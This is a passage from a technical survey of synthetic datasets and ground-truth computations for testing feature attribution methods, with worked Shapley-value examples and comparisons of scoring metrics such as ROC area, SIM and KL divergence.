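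In one respect, the generator makes interventional methods look safer than they are. It draws the multiplier independently of the month and hour, so replacing it with a value from another sample can't create an impossible combination of the three. Real temperature depends strongly on month and hour, so the same replacement could produce a 30 °C day in winter. Interventional methods can still create other impossible combinations in the synthetic data, for example by pairing one sample's past load with holidays that don't match the ones that shaped it.

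The multiplier also acts immediately, while a real building cools slowly and may need more heating a day after a cold night. Testing whether a method finds the correct delay would require a delayed effect in the generator and a separate attribution for each time step. Hertel and colleagues treat each covariate's whole two-week series as one feature, so their test wouldn't detect timing errors even if the generator had delays.

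### Generators built to test forecasts

Other generators include some of the missing features but have a different purpose. Pineda Arango, Mercado and colleagues (2025), in *ChronosX*, created 32 synthetic datasets to find out whether forecasting models make good use of covariates. Each dataset has 100 daily series of 1,827 days, or five years. Each series combines a main signal with one covariate:

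$$z_t=\hat z_t\odot x_t$$

Here *z* is the target, *ẑ* is the main signal, *x* is the covariate, and the circled dot stands for either addition or multiplication. The simplest main signal is a weekly sine wave. The second adds monthly and yearly waves, the third also has random phases and a trend, and the fourth adds noise. The covariate can be short spikes, to mimic events like a power failure; steps, to mimic a sustained discount; smooth bell curves, to mimic a festive season; or a series in which each value depends on earlier ones. Combining the four signals, four covariates and two operations gives 32 datasets.

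This design varies one ingredient at a time, unlike the single dataset of Hertel and colleagues. If a method did well on additive spikes and badly on multiplicative spikes, the interaction would be the likely cause. But Pineda Arango and colleagues used the datasets only to score forecasts. They also removed the covariate inputs from their own model, and its forecasts got worse. This shows that the covariates help overall, but not how much a particular spike contributed to a particular day's forecast.

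Testing attributions on these datasets would require three additions. First, the designer needs a rule for dividing the target between the signal and the covariate. When the two are added, the covariate's contribution is its value minus its average, but when they are multiplied, the effect of each depends on the other, and the division depends on the value function. Second, the designer has to decide which inputs should receive credit for the weekly wave, because the main signal isn't an input and reaches the model only through past values of the target, which already mix it with the covariate. Third, the datasets need more covariates. With only one, which always affects the target, they can't be used to detect a method that credits irrelevant inputs or divides credit badly between redundant ones. A second series of spikes with no effect on the target would be easy to add.

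*SynForecast* (Sprangers, Challu and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library with 32 generators, ranging from random walks to simulated energy load and vital signs. The library can add sudden changes in level or trend, isolated anomalies and missing values to the output of any generator. It draws the random numbers for these additions separately, so a researcher can generate the same series twice, once with a sudden change and once without. The difference between the two versions is exactly what the change contributed to each value.

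Sprangers and colleagues used such pairs to test three forecasting methods on monthly series with a single jump in level. A jump within the last 18 months greatly increased the error of a neural network that uses only those months as input, but an earlier jump barely affected it. The same pairs could be used to check whether an attribution method identifies the jump as important when it changes the forecast.

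The library's covariates are less suitable. According to the documentation from Nixtla, the library's developer, it computes the numeric covariates from the target. They include random noise with a chosen correlation to the target, a delayed copy of the target and a moving average of it. In one example, a column named "price" has a correlation of 0.7 with the target. The generator doesn't use this price to calculate the target, but a model trained on the data may rely on it heavily. Generating the price first and calculating the target from it would make a clearer test of attributions. A delayed copy needs particular care because, with a delay of seven days and a forecast of 30 days, it would include target values that the model is supposed to predict.

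The library can also mark where it inserted anomalies, sudden changes and missing values. These flags are ground-truth masks for training and testing detectors, and they record where something happened but not how much it contributed. The flag for a sudden change marks only the moment of the change. A jump in level affects every later value, so a method that correctly credits the later values would score badly against this mask. An example in the documentation adds the hour and the weekday as columns to a random walk that depends on neither, and such columns could serve as irrelevant inputs.

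Sprangers and colleagues trained small models on synthetic series and tested them on real ones from the M4 forecasting competition. On hourly data, their neural network's error was 2.4 to 5.4 times that of simply repeating the value from 24 hours earlier, mainly because few of the synthetic series had a daily cycle. On a scale where 1 means a perfectly regular cycle, the typical strength of the daily cycle was 0.03 in the synthetic series and 0.92 in the real ones. Adding daily and weekly cycles reduced the errors by 43 to 63%. A test of attributions on the original series would have had the same gap, so a good score would have been almost no evidence that a method could explain daily patterns. Measuring the strength of the main cycles in both kinds of data is an easy way to find this problem before running a test.

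### A small generator for worked examples

The full load generator has too many parts for calculations by hand. A much smaller one keeps its central interaction, between the hour and the multiplier:

$$y=s(h)\,(0.5+0.5\,m)$$

The hour *h* takes each of its 24 values with equal probability, and *s* is a daily curve that averages zero over those hours. The multiplier *m* also has a mean of zero and is independent of the hour, so the interventional and observational value functions are equal. The target includes no noise or past load, so a model can predict it perfectly from the two inputs.

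One possible curve is *s*(*h*) = −cos(2π*h*/24), which is −1 at midnight, 0 at 6 in the morning and 1 at noon. If *m* lies between −1 and 1, the bracket lies between 0 and 1, so the multiplier can flatten the curve but never turn it upside down. Some values of the target are:

| Hour | *m* = −0.5 | *m* = 0 | *m* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight | −0.25 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| 6 in the morning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
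| Noon | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

For any fixed value of *m*, the target averages zero over the day because the positive and negative hours cancel. A method that examined each input separately would detect no effect from the multiplier, although at noon raising *m* from 0 to 1 doubles the target and lowering *m* to −1 reduces the target to zero.

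## Calculating the true attributions from the generator

Knowing the formula for the target isn't enough to know how much each input contributed to it. The contributions are easy to calculate if the formula adds up a separate term for each input, harder if the inputs interact, and harder still if one input gives information about another.

### Generators that add separate terms

A generator is additive if the target is a sum of terms that each depend on one input:

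$$F(x)=C_1(x_1)+C_2(x_2)+\dots+C_d(x_d)$$

Moving input *i* from a reference value *r* to its actual value changes the target by *C*(*x*) − *C*(*r*), whatever the other inputs are. Its marginal contribution is therefore the same for every coalition, so its Shapley value, which averages these contributions, is also *C*(*x*) − *C*(*r*). If absent features take their values from the data instead of a fixed reference point, as under the interventional rule, the average of *C* replaces *C*(*r*).

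*AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses the linear case for a synthetic dataset with 20 features. Each feature's true attribution is its weight times its distance from the training mean, which is zero for the 15 noise features. The paper then takes the absolute values and scales them to add up to 1.

*Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes, 2021) presents a nonlinear benchmark built on the same principle. It imitates the task of predicting a region's climate from the surface temperature of the world's oceans. The inputs are one million random maps with 458 grid points each, and each value represents how far the sea surface is from its usual temperature for the season. The values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlations between grid points come from monthly observations, so neighbouring points tend to have similar values.

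At each grid point, a piecewise linear function with five break points and six random slopes converts the local temperature into a contribution to the target. The function equals zero when the input is zero. Mamalakis and colleagues gave neighbouring points similar slopes because nearby parts of the ocean should have similar effects. The target is the sum of the 458 contributions. A linear regression explains only 65% of its variance and a neural network explains just over 99%, so the overall function is far from linear even though it is additive.

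The ground-truth attribution of each grid point is the value of its own function, with an ocean at its usual temperature as the reference point. Mamalakis and colleagues released these attributions with the data as the *CSU Synthetic Attribution Benchmark Dataset* (2022).

Suppose one of the functions has a slope of 1 between 0 and 1 and a slope of 3 above that. At an input of 2, the true attribution is 1 + 3 = 4. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero also give 4, because they multiply the input by the average slope between 0 and 2, which is 2. Input times gradient, a simpler method, multiplies the input by the slope at 2 and gives 6.

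The choice of reference point matters more here than in a linear generator. A function that is 0 below zero and has a slope of 1 above it has an average of about 0.4 over a standard normal input. At an input of zero, the benchmark's attribution is 0, but the interventional Shapley value is about −0.4. A SHAP explainer that fills in absent features from ordinary background data would therefore score lower on this benchmark because it uses a different reference point, even if it computes its Shapley values correctly.

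Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, show how much the baseline can change the attributions, using a network that estimates the global mean temperature from a map. The network estimates 15.4 °C for a map of 2022 from a climate simulation. With an all-zero map as the baseline, the attributions add up to 15.4 °C and come mainly from the zone between 55° south and 55° north. With the average map for 1850–1880 as the baseline, they add up to 1.3 °C, and the Himalayas, which hardly mattered with the all-zero baseline, become one of the most important regions.

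The benchmark's attributions also don't account for correlations between grid points. Under the observational rule, a warm point's attribution would partly reflect what its value implies about neighbouring points. Because the function is additive, the benchmark can't test how a method divides an interaction's effect among features.

### Two inputs that multiply

The small load generator, *y* = *s*(*h*)(0.5 + 0.5*m*), has an interaction and still allows exact calculation. Take an hour at which the daily curve *s* is 0.8, and a multiplier *m* of 0.4. The target is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Both *s* and *m* average zero and are independent, which gives these coalition values:

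| Known inputs | Expected target |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Hour | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |
| *m* | 0 × 0.7 = 0 |
| Hour and *m* | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 |

The hour adds 0.4 if it joins first and 0.56 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0.48. The multiplier adds 0 if it joins first and 0.16 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0.08. For any other hour and multiplier, the same steps give

$$\phi_h=0.5\,s+0.25\,s\,m,\qquad \phi_m=0.25\,s\,m$$

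Each input receives half of the term that involves both, 0.5*sm*. At night, when *s* is negative, a positive multiplier has a negative attribution.

The equal split follows from the Shapley definition, and other definitions give different attributions. In the next table, *s* and *m* are the two inputs, and zero is the reference for both.

| Definition | *s* | *m* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
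| Input times gradient | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Shapley value | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.56 |

Gradients measure sensitivity, so they don't have to add up to 0.56. Input times gradient counts the full interaction for both inputs, so its sum is 0.16 too high. The last two definitions agree for this formula but not for every formula, as the earlier example of the minimum of two inputs showed.

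Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, addressed this problem by calculating a separate ground truth for each definition. They used the Lorenz-63 system, three equations for a simplified flow of heated fluid whose solutions are chaotic, and trained a network to predict its state a short time ahead. They derived the true gradients, input-times-gradient values and integrated gradients from the equations alone. The gradient group of methods and the input-times-gradient group had almost no correlation with each other when signs were taken into account. Higgs and colleagues therefore treat each ground truth as valid only for methods that share its definition.

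*AGOP-IxG* has a second dataset whose formulas contain products such as *x*₂*x*₃, and it uses input times gradient as the ground truth for that dataset. The paper's proposed method is itself a version of input times gradient, which probably gives it an advantage over methods that estimate Shapley values.

A ground truth can also match a method too closely. In *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*, Amiri, Weber and colleagues (2020) generated data from equations for loan approval and for the energy used in travel, then tested LIME on networks trained on that data. To get true attributions in LIME's format, they fitted the same kind of regression as LIME, with the same settings, to generated points near the one being explained. This makes the numbers comparable, but if a linear model describes the equation badly around some point, the ground truth has the same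 fault as the explanation and the test can't detect it.

### A lag that contains the same information as the hour

Forecasting models usually get past values of the target as well. Suppose that the multiplier in the small generator was 0 throughout last week. The load at the same hour a week ago was then half of *s*, so doubling this lag gives *s* exactly. The formula for the target still uses only the hour and *m*.

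Under the interventional rule, the attributions don't change either. The lag gets 0, the hour 0.48 and the multiplier 0.08. Under the observational rule, the lag is as informative as the hour:

| Known inputs | Observational value |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Hour | 0.4 |
| Lag | 0.4 |
| *m* | 0 |
| Hour and lag | 0.4 |
| Hour and *m* | 0.56 |
| Lag and *m* | 0.56 |
| All three | 0.56 |

The hour adds 0.4 to the empty coalition, 0 to the lag, 0.56 to *m*, and 0 to the lag and *m* together. With the Shapley weights for three features, its attribution is

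$$\phi_h=\tfrac13(0.4)+\tfrac16(0)+\tfrac16(0.56)+\tfrac13(0)=0.227$$

The lag has the same marginal contributions and also gets 0.227. The multiplier adds nothing to the empty coalition and 0.16 to each of the other three, so it gets

$$\phi_m=\tfrac13(0)+\tfrac16(0.16)+\tfrac16(0.16)+\tfrac13(0.16)=0.107$$

The three attributions add up to 0.56, apart from rounding. The multiplier gained credit even though the lag contains no information about it, because *m* affects the expected target only once *s* is known. With two inputs that reveal *s*, the multiplier comes after at least one of them in two thirds of the orders instead of half.

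*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) criticises observational Shapley values for dividing credit equally between dependent inputs regardless of which one influences the other. In this example, the hour affected last week's load, but last week's load has no effect on this week's. Giving the lag 0.227 is therefore misleading to someone who wants to know what drives the load, though equal credit is reasonable for someone who wants to know which records help to forecast it, because either record alone is enough.

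The equality disappears if the daily curve differs between samples, as it does in the load generator of Hertel and colleagues. Knowing the hour then gives only the curve's average value, while knowing the lag gives this sample's curve. Suppose the curve averages 0.6 at this hour but is 0.8 in this sample. The value of the hour alone falls to 0.3, the value of the hour and *m* together falls to 0.42, and the other six values stay the same. The attributions become 0.17 for the hour, 0.29 for the lag and 0.10 for the multiplier.

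### The ground truth for the load generator

Hertel and colleagues calculate their ground truth with PermutationSHAP, using the generator in place of a trained model. The eight features are the past load and the seven covariates, each taken as a whole series. To find the value of a coalition for one test sample, they

1. keep the known inputs as they are in the sample,
2. draw new values for the absent inputs from the generator's recipe,
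3. generate the load for the second week from these inputs, and
4. repeat this 1,000 times and average the resulting load curves.

PermutationSHAP turns these coalition values into attributions, and every feature gets 168 of them, one for each hour of the forecast.

Drawing all the absent inputs freely would create contradictions, such as a weekday or a holiday that starts at 3 in the afternoon instead of at midnight. Three rules prevent this by leaving some absent inputs unchanged:

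- If the weekday is known, the hour stays the same.
- If the holiday flag is known and the sample contains a holiday, the hour stays the same.
- If the past load is known, the calendar inputs, last week's multiplier and the daily curves for workdays, Saturdays and Sundays all stay the same.

The third rule has the largest effect. The generator builds the past load from the calendar, so a week of hourly values contains information about the calendar. The daily wave shows roughly what time it is, and the flatter days show where the weekend falls. A random new weekday would move the weekend and contradict the known load.

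The rules are intended to make the ground truth observational, and Hertel and colleagues describe it as true to the data. The rules also determine how much credit each input can get. The hour changes the expected load only if it is added before the weekday, the past load and, in a sample with a holiday, the holiday flag. All of these inputs, including the hour, are equally likely to come first, so the hour gets credit in a quarter of the orders if there is a holiday and in a third if there isn't. Each day has a 10% chance of being a holiday, so almost four fifths of the two-week samples contain at least one.

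Similarly, the month gets credit only when it is added before the past load, which happens in half the orders. In those orders, March raises the expected load by about 0.05, so the month's true attribution is about 0.025, and the past load gets the rest. The ground truth therefore already accounts for the month's redundancy.

This calculation treats the past load as a single feature, so the ground truth doesn't show which past day mattered, as Hertel and colleagues note in a preprint. It also isn't fully comparable with methods that treat each day as a separate feature, such as WindowSHAP. If the small generator had seven lags, one for each past day, and each revealed *s*, every lag would get an observational value of 0.052, for a total of 0.366, compared with 0.227 for the single lag. SHAPformer avoids this problem with Owen values, a variant of Shapley values that first calculates the credit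 for the past load as a whole and then divides it among the days.

### Possible errors and how to check for them

The hand-written rules only approximate the observational value function, because they either keep an absent input's exact value or give it a new one as if nothing were known about it. This is correct for the weekday and the hour, because knowing one is enough to know the other. It is less accurate for the past load, which gives only partial information about some things and none about others.

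For example, the generator draws next week's holidays independently, so the past load contains no information about them. However, the third rule keeps "all calendric information", and its wording doesn't distinguish between the two weeks. Suppose next Tuesday is a holiday and only the past load is known. The expected curve should be 94.5% of the size of a normal workday curve, because there is a 90% chance of a workday curve and a 10% chance of a Sunday curve, which averages 45% of that size. If the software keeps the actual holiday flags, the expected curve shrinks to 45%. The past load then gets credit for a holiday that can't be predicted from it, and the holiday flag gets too little credit.

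The multiplier poses a similar problem. A past load of 0.56 could come from a curve value of 0.8 and a multiplier of 0.4, or from 1.12 and 0, and the rule supplies the true combination. This does little harm if next week's multiplier continues from last week's final value, because the expected load then stays near 0.56 either way. But if the software starts a new random walk that averages zero, the expected load falls to 0.4. The multiplier would then get credit for a difference of 0.16 that was already clear from the past load. Hertel and colleagues don't specify which they do.

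Noise causes a smaller error in the same direction as the holiday problem. The rule treats the daily curves as exactly known, although the past load contains noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each hour of the Saturday curve appears only once in the look-back window, so a forecaster can't average this noise away.

Sampling adds random errors to these systematic ones. According to the recipe, the load has a standard deviation of roughly 0.33, so when no inputs are known, the average of 1,000 independent draws has a standard error of about 0.01. That is small compared with the effect of the hour but considerable compared with the month's attribution of 0.025. Knowing more inputs reduces the error, and so does averaging over many orders. Hertel and colleagues used ten orders for the explanations they timed, but they don't say how many they used for the ground truth. Random errors also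 don't cancel in global attributions, which add up absolute values, so even an irrelevant input gets a little importance.

Checking that the attributions add up to the difference between the full and the empty coalition misses most errors, because Shapley values add up correctly even if the values of all the coalitions in between are wrong. The two random covariates are a better check, since their true attributions are exactly zero and anything the procedure assigns to them is sampling error. A builder can also repeat the calculation with new random numbers and compare the results. *ExplainerPFN* (2026), which trains a network to predict Shapley values, also varies the estimation algorithm so that its training labels don't all share the bias of one algorithm.

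Evaluating every coalition avoids the error from choosing random orders. *CAS* (2026) does this exactly for all eight coalitions in a benchmark with three yes-or-no interventions. Eight features have 256 coalitions, but 64 are enough for the load generator because the random covariates never change the load. At 1,000 draws each, that comes to 64,000 simulated curves per test sample, which is modest for such a simple generator.

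Programming mistakes are easiest to find on functions with known answers. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) runs its attribution software on additive and quadratic functions and matches the analytic values to within 10⁻¹³. For the load generator, the example with the hour, the lag and *m* would be a better test because it includes a dependency. Correct software should return 0.227 for the hour, 0.227 for the lag and 0.107 for *m*. Without the rule that connects the lag to the hour, it would return 0.48, 0 and 0.08.

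None of these checks would find a rule that is wrong for the full generator. An observational coalition value can help find one because it is the forecast with the lowest expected squared error given the known inputs. A builder could train a separate model on the past load alone and compare its errors with those of the coalition value over thousands of samples. If the coalition value forecasts much better than any model can, the rules are probably leaking information that the past load doesn't contain, such as next week's holidays. If the trained model forecasts better, the rules are discarding information, as they would if they restarted the multiplier.

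A builder who can redesign the generator can avoid hand-written rules by giving all the inputs a joint normal distribution. The distribution of any subset given the rest then has an exact formula, which *Causal Integrated Gradients* uses to calculate observational values. This makes the data less realistic, because weekdays and holiday flags aren't normally distributed.

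## Scoring an explanation against the truth

The ground truth for the load generator gives every feature a signed amount for every forecast hour. Some other tests provide only a ranking of the inputs by importance, and many provide only a ground-truth mask. A tester can reduce signed amounts to a ranking or a mask but can't recover the amounts from either, so the kind of ground truth limits which scores a tester can use.

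| Truth | What it records | Suitable scores |
|---|---|---|
| Signed amounts | How far each input raises or lowers the output | Mean absolute error; SIM and KL divergence if the signs don't matter |
| Ranking | Which inputs matter more than others | Rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the opposite order |
| Mask | Which inputs contain the planted signal | Areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves, relevance mass accuracy, relevance rank accuracy |

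These scores can disagree, as a hypothetical example shows. Three methods explain a forecast with six inputs, and none of them forces its attributions to add up to the right total.

| Input | Truth | Even | Concentrated | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | +0.50 | +0.22 | +0.55 | −0.50 |
| Lag | +0.30 | +0.20 | +0.33 | −0.30 |
| Holiday flag | −0.20 | −0.18 | −0.01 | +0.20 |
| Random covariate 1 | 0 | +0.14 | +0.07 | 0 |
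| Random covariate 2 | 0 | +0.13 | +0.02 | 0 |
| Random covariate 3 | 0 | +0.13 | +0.02 | 0 |

The even method ranks the relevant inputs first but attributes far too much to the random covariates. The concentrated method gives nearly correct attributions for the hour and the lag but attributes almost nothing to the holiday. The reversed method gives every attribution the correct size but the wrong sign.

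### Errors in the amounts

The mean absolute error is the average distance between an attribution and its true value. Hertel and colleagues use it for both local and global attributions. For *M* samples, *N* features and *H* forecast hours, the local error is

$$E_{\text{local}}=\frac{1}{MNH}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\bigl|\hat\phi_{m,i,h}-\phi_{m,i,h}\bigr|$$

where φ is the true attribution and φ with a hat is the explanation's. In the example, the error is 0.133 for the even method, 0.063 for the concentrated one and 0.333 for the reversed one. No other score in this section penalises the reversed signs.

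The local error has the same units as the target, so errors aren't comparable across datasets with different scales. It also has to be compared with a baseline, because an explanation that assigned zero to every input would have an error of 0.167 here, only slightly worse than the even method. That baseline error would be even smaller in a dataset with many irrelevant inputs.

The global error applies the same formula to the importance percentages. If the example were the whole dataset, the true percentages would be 50, 30, 20 and three zeros. The even method would be off by 13.3 percentage points on average, the concentrated method would be off by 6.3, and the reversed method would have no error. Because both sets of percentages add up to 100, the global error can't exceed 200/*N* points for *N* features, or 25 points for the eight features of the load dataset.

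### Rankings and masks

The mask in the example contains the hour, the lag and the holiday flag. To score an explanation against it, a tester usually takes the absolute value of each attribution, then lowers a threshold from the largest value to the smallest. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of the mask's inputs above each threshold against the share of the other inputs above it.

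The area under this curve is the probability that a random input from the mask has a larger attribution than a random input from outside it. A random ranking has an area of about 0.5. The even method scores a perfect 1 because it ranks all three relevant inputs first. The concentrated method ranks the holiday last, which puts three of the nine pairs of relevant and irrelevant inputs in the wrong order and gives an area of 0.67.

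The precision-recall curve plots precision, the share of the inputs above the threshold that belong to the mask, against recall, the share of the mask that lies above the threshold. For the concentrated method, precision is 1 when the hour passes the threshold, 1 when the lag does and 1/2 when the holiday does. The average of these three values, 0.83, is a common estimate of the area under the curve.

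The areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves can differ widely when the ground-truth mask is small. Suppose 10 of 1,000 inputs contain the signal and an explanation ranks 50 irrelevant inputs above all 10. The ROC area is still 0.95, because the 10 outrank the other 940 irrelevant inputs. The precision-recall area is about 0.10, which better reflects what a user reading the list from the top would see.

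Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, introduced two simpler scores for masks. They trained a network to answer questions about computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. The pixels of that sphere are the mask. If *R* is the nonnegative attribution of each pixel and *G* is the mask, the scores are

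$$\text{mass accuracy}=\frac{\sum_{k\in G}R_k}{\sum_{k}R_k},\qquad \text{rank accuracy}=\frac{|\text{top}_{|G|}(R)\cap G|}{|G|}$$

Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the mask. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-ranked pixels that fall inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels in the mask. In the example, the even method has a mass accuracy of 0.60 and a rank accuracy of 1, while the concentrated method has 0.89 and 0.67.

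Arras and colleagues wanted scores that don't require an explanation to cover the whole object, because a network may recognise a sphere from part of it. Mass accuracy meets this aim, since an explanation that puts all its attribution on one pixel of the sphere scores 1. Rank accuracy only partly meets it, because a perfect score requires every pixel inside the mask to outrank every pixel outside.

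Both scores need one nonnegative number per pixel, but a colour image has three signed attributions per pixel. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining them and reported the best result for each attribution method and score. A user without a ground truth can't check which way works best, so they may not match these results.

### Comparing shares of importance

SIM, short for similarity, and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compare how an explanation and the truth distribute importance. Both are common in research on eye movements, where they compare predicted and actual maps of where people look. The tester first drops the signs and scales the explanation *e* and the truth *g* to add up to 1. Then

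$$\text{SIM}=\sum_i \min(e_i,g_i),\qquad \text{KL}=\sum_i g_i\log\frac{g_i}{e_i}$$

SIM measures the overlap between the explanation and the ground truth. If they are identical, SIM is 1 and KL is 0. KL grows without limit as the explanation's share of attribution on a relevant input approaches zero, so software adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.

| Score | Even | Concentrated | Reversed |
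|---|---|---|---|
| Local mean absolute error (lower is better) | 0.133 | 0.063 | 0.333 |
| ROC area | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 0.60 | 0.89 | 1 |
| SIM | 0.60 | 0.81 | 1 |
| KL divergence (lower is better) | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0 |

The even method scores better on ROC area, the concentrated method scores better on SIM, and the two score almost the same on KL. All three results are correct. ROC area depends only on the order of the attributions, so it does not penalise the even method for giving 40% of its credit to random covariates. SIM does, because that credit reduces the overlap with the true explanation.

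KL is the metric most sensitive to the holiday receiving too little credit. If the concentrated method cut the holiday's credit from 0.01 to 0.001 and gave the difference to a random covariate, SIM would fall only from 0.81 to 0.80, but KL would rise from 0.52 to 0.98. The global error provides no information beyond SIM, because it always equals 200 × (1 − SIM)/*N* percentage points.

Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, tested how metrics respond to missing values in real eye-movement data. They took the correct map for each of 300 photographs and set a random quarter of its above-average pixels to zero. The ROC area lost 17% of its lead over a uniform map, which has the same value everywhere, and SIM lost 33%. The KL score, where lower is better, was 2.55, worse than the uniform map's 2.09. A method designed to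 highlight only a few inputs will therefore do badly on KL even if those inputs are right.

SIM has no fixed chance level either. The uniform map scored 0.33 on the photographs, while a uniform explanation of the six-input forecast would score 0.50. A SIM value is hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the score of an uninformative explanation.

### LIME and gradients on bird silhouettes

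Miró-Nicolau and colleagues found a disagreement of the same kind with real explanation methods. They reduced pictures of synthetic birds to silhouettes and trained a network to distinguish 47 classes by shape. The ground truth again came from removing one part at a time, such as the beak or the tail. Their averages for four of the six methods on held-out images were:

| Method | ROC area | SIM | KL divergence |
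|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.932 | 0.293 | 1.217 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.848 | 0.342 | 1.551 |
| Gradient | 0.500 | 0.378 | 1.903 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.510 | 0.380 | 1.905 |

LIME had the best ROC area and KL of the six methods but the worst SIM. This is probably because LIME and KernelSHAP worked on patches of similar neighbouring pixels, which separate the bird from the background. They gave the background little or no credit, which is enough for a high ROC area, but they divided the credit badly among the parts of the bird.

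Miró-Nicolau and colleagues report low ROC areas for the gradient methods. The simpler reading is that gradients ranked the important pixels no better than random ones, but they attribute the low areas to a penalty for highlighting the centre of the image. This is doubtful because they used a variant of the ROC area that compares important pixels with pixels drawn evenly from the whole image. Bylinskii and colleagues show that the penalty belongs to a different variant, which draws the comparison pixels from places that people looked at in other images.

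The methods also differed greatly in consistency, which the SIM averages don't show. The gradient method's scores had a standard deviation of 0.427. For a score between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.378, that is possible only if at least two thirds of the images scored below 0.2 or above 0.8. Gradients were therefore nearly right about some birds and nearly useless for others. LIME was more consistently mediocre, with a standard deviation of 0.164. Its average SIM was 0.085 lower, which is only weak evidence that gradients give better explanations.

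### Masks from planted signals

For time series, a tester can get a mask with almost no extra work. The generator produces a background series without any useful information, adds a pattern within a short window and records where the window is.

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady et al., 2020) introduced the benchmark that many later ones copied. Each sample is a grid of 50 features by 50 time steps. The generator adds 1 to the cells inside a box for one class and subtracts 1 for the other. The box may be in the middle, move between samples, or cover only a few time steps or a few features. Combining these layouts with seven kinds of background, from plain noise to irregularly sampled waves, gave 70 datasets.

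Ismail and colleagues explained networks that were more than 95% accurate and scored the explanations by precision and recall, weighted by the size of the attributions. The methods often identified the right time steps but assigned importance to nearly all 50 features at those steps, including the uninformative ones. The type of network affected the scores more than the choice of explanation method. A benchmark that tested several methods on a single network could therefore produce a ranking that doesn't hold for other networks.

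Höllig, Thoma and Grimm (2023), in *XTSC-Bench*, reused the recipe for 120 datasets, half with one feature and half with several, and added the two scores of Arras and colleagues. Rank accuracy was higher than mass accuracy on average. Like the even method in the example, the explanations tended to rank the planted cells near the top but give them too small a share of the total attribution. *Evaluating feature attribution for multivariate time series data* (2025), a master's dissertation from North-West University in South Africa, describes another testbed, in which each dataset's characteristics can be adjusted.

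Each group had been writing its own generator, so Baer released the Python package xaitimesynth in March 2026 as a common tool. A user picks a background for each class, such as noise, a random walk or a seasonal wave, and a pattern, such as a peak or a pulse. The package adds the pattern to the background at a fixed or random position and stores the mask. For series with several channels, the user can align the windows across channels or let them differ. One of its examples has 100 time steps of noise, with a smooth pulse in one class and a burst of oscillation in the other, each covering 30 steps.

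The package calculates eight scores, including both areas and both of the scores from Arras and colleagues. It also offers a mean absolute error, which differs from the error that Hertel and colleagues use because it compares the attributions with the zeros and ones of the mask. In the six-input example, even the true attributions would have an error of 0.4, because the mask has a value of 1 for each of the inputs with attributions of +0.50, +0.30 and −0.20.

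### What a mask leaves out

A mask doesn't record the sign or size of a feature's effect, so an explanation can score perfectly against it and still get both wrong. This is a serious gap for a forecast, because an explanation in which a holiday raises the load could score as well as one in which it lowers the load.

A mask also doesn't show how much of the window a model needs. Suppose the background is noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the pattern raises the series by 1 in one class and by 2 in the other for 60 steps. The average of 16 of those steps has a standard error of 0.25, which is small enough to tell the classes apart about 98% of the time. A network that located the raised stretch and used only 16 steps of it would be highly accurate, and a correct explanation of that network would leave out most of the mask.

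Some steps inside a window contain hardly any signal. The oscillation that Baer and colleagues planted in their 2025 experiments repeats every 10 steps, so it is zero at every fifth step. Their pulse fades towards both ends, and in a 60-step window it is below a tenth of its peak at 17 steps. The mask marks all of these steps as planted, so an explanation that rightly gives them no importance scores lower on rank accuracy and the precision-recall area, but not on mass accuracy.

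### Masks compared with perturbation scores

The conflict Baer and colleagues found between perturbation scores and planted patterns depended on the kind of pattern. Each series had 150 time steps of noise and one pattern at a random position. The pattern was a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a trend that climbed from zero. In four datasets, the pattern lasted 60 steps in both classes but had twice the amplitude in class 1. In the other four, it had the same amplitude in both classes but lasted 30 steps in class 0 and 60 in class 1.

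The researchers trained two networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, on 1,000 time series per dataset. Accuracy was at least 90% except for InceptionTime on pulses of different amplitude, where it was 72%. They then explained 300 test series per dataset with gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion, which replaces part of the input and records how the output changes.

The score against the mask was the precision-recall area. A random ranking has an area equal to the share of the series that the mask covers, written *p* below, which is 20% for the short patterns and 40% for the long ones. Baer and colleagues corrected for this so that 0 means random and 1 means perfect:

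$$\text{corrected area}=\frac{\text{area}-p}{1-p}$$

The perturbation metric was the degradation score. Computing it involves replacing time steps one by one with zeros or fresh noise, once starting with the most important steps and once with the least important. The score is the average gap in the network's confidence between the two runs. It ranges from −1 to 1, and higher is better.

Explanations matched the mask better for class 1, which had the stronger or longer pattern, in seven of the eight datasets. The degradation score was better for class 0 in six of the eight. For sine waves of different amplitude, for example, occlusion applied to ResNet had a corrected area of 0.31 for the weak wave and 0.68 for the strong one, but its degradation scores with zeros as replacements were 0.56 and 0.23, respectively. Across individual series, the rank correlation between the two scores ranged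 from −0.18 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and class.

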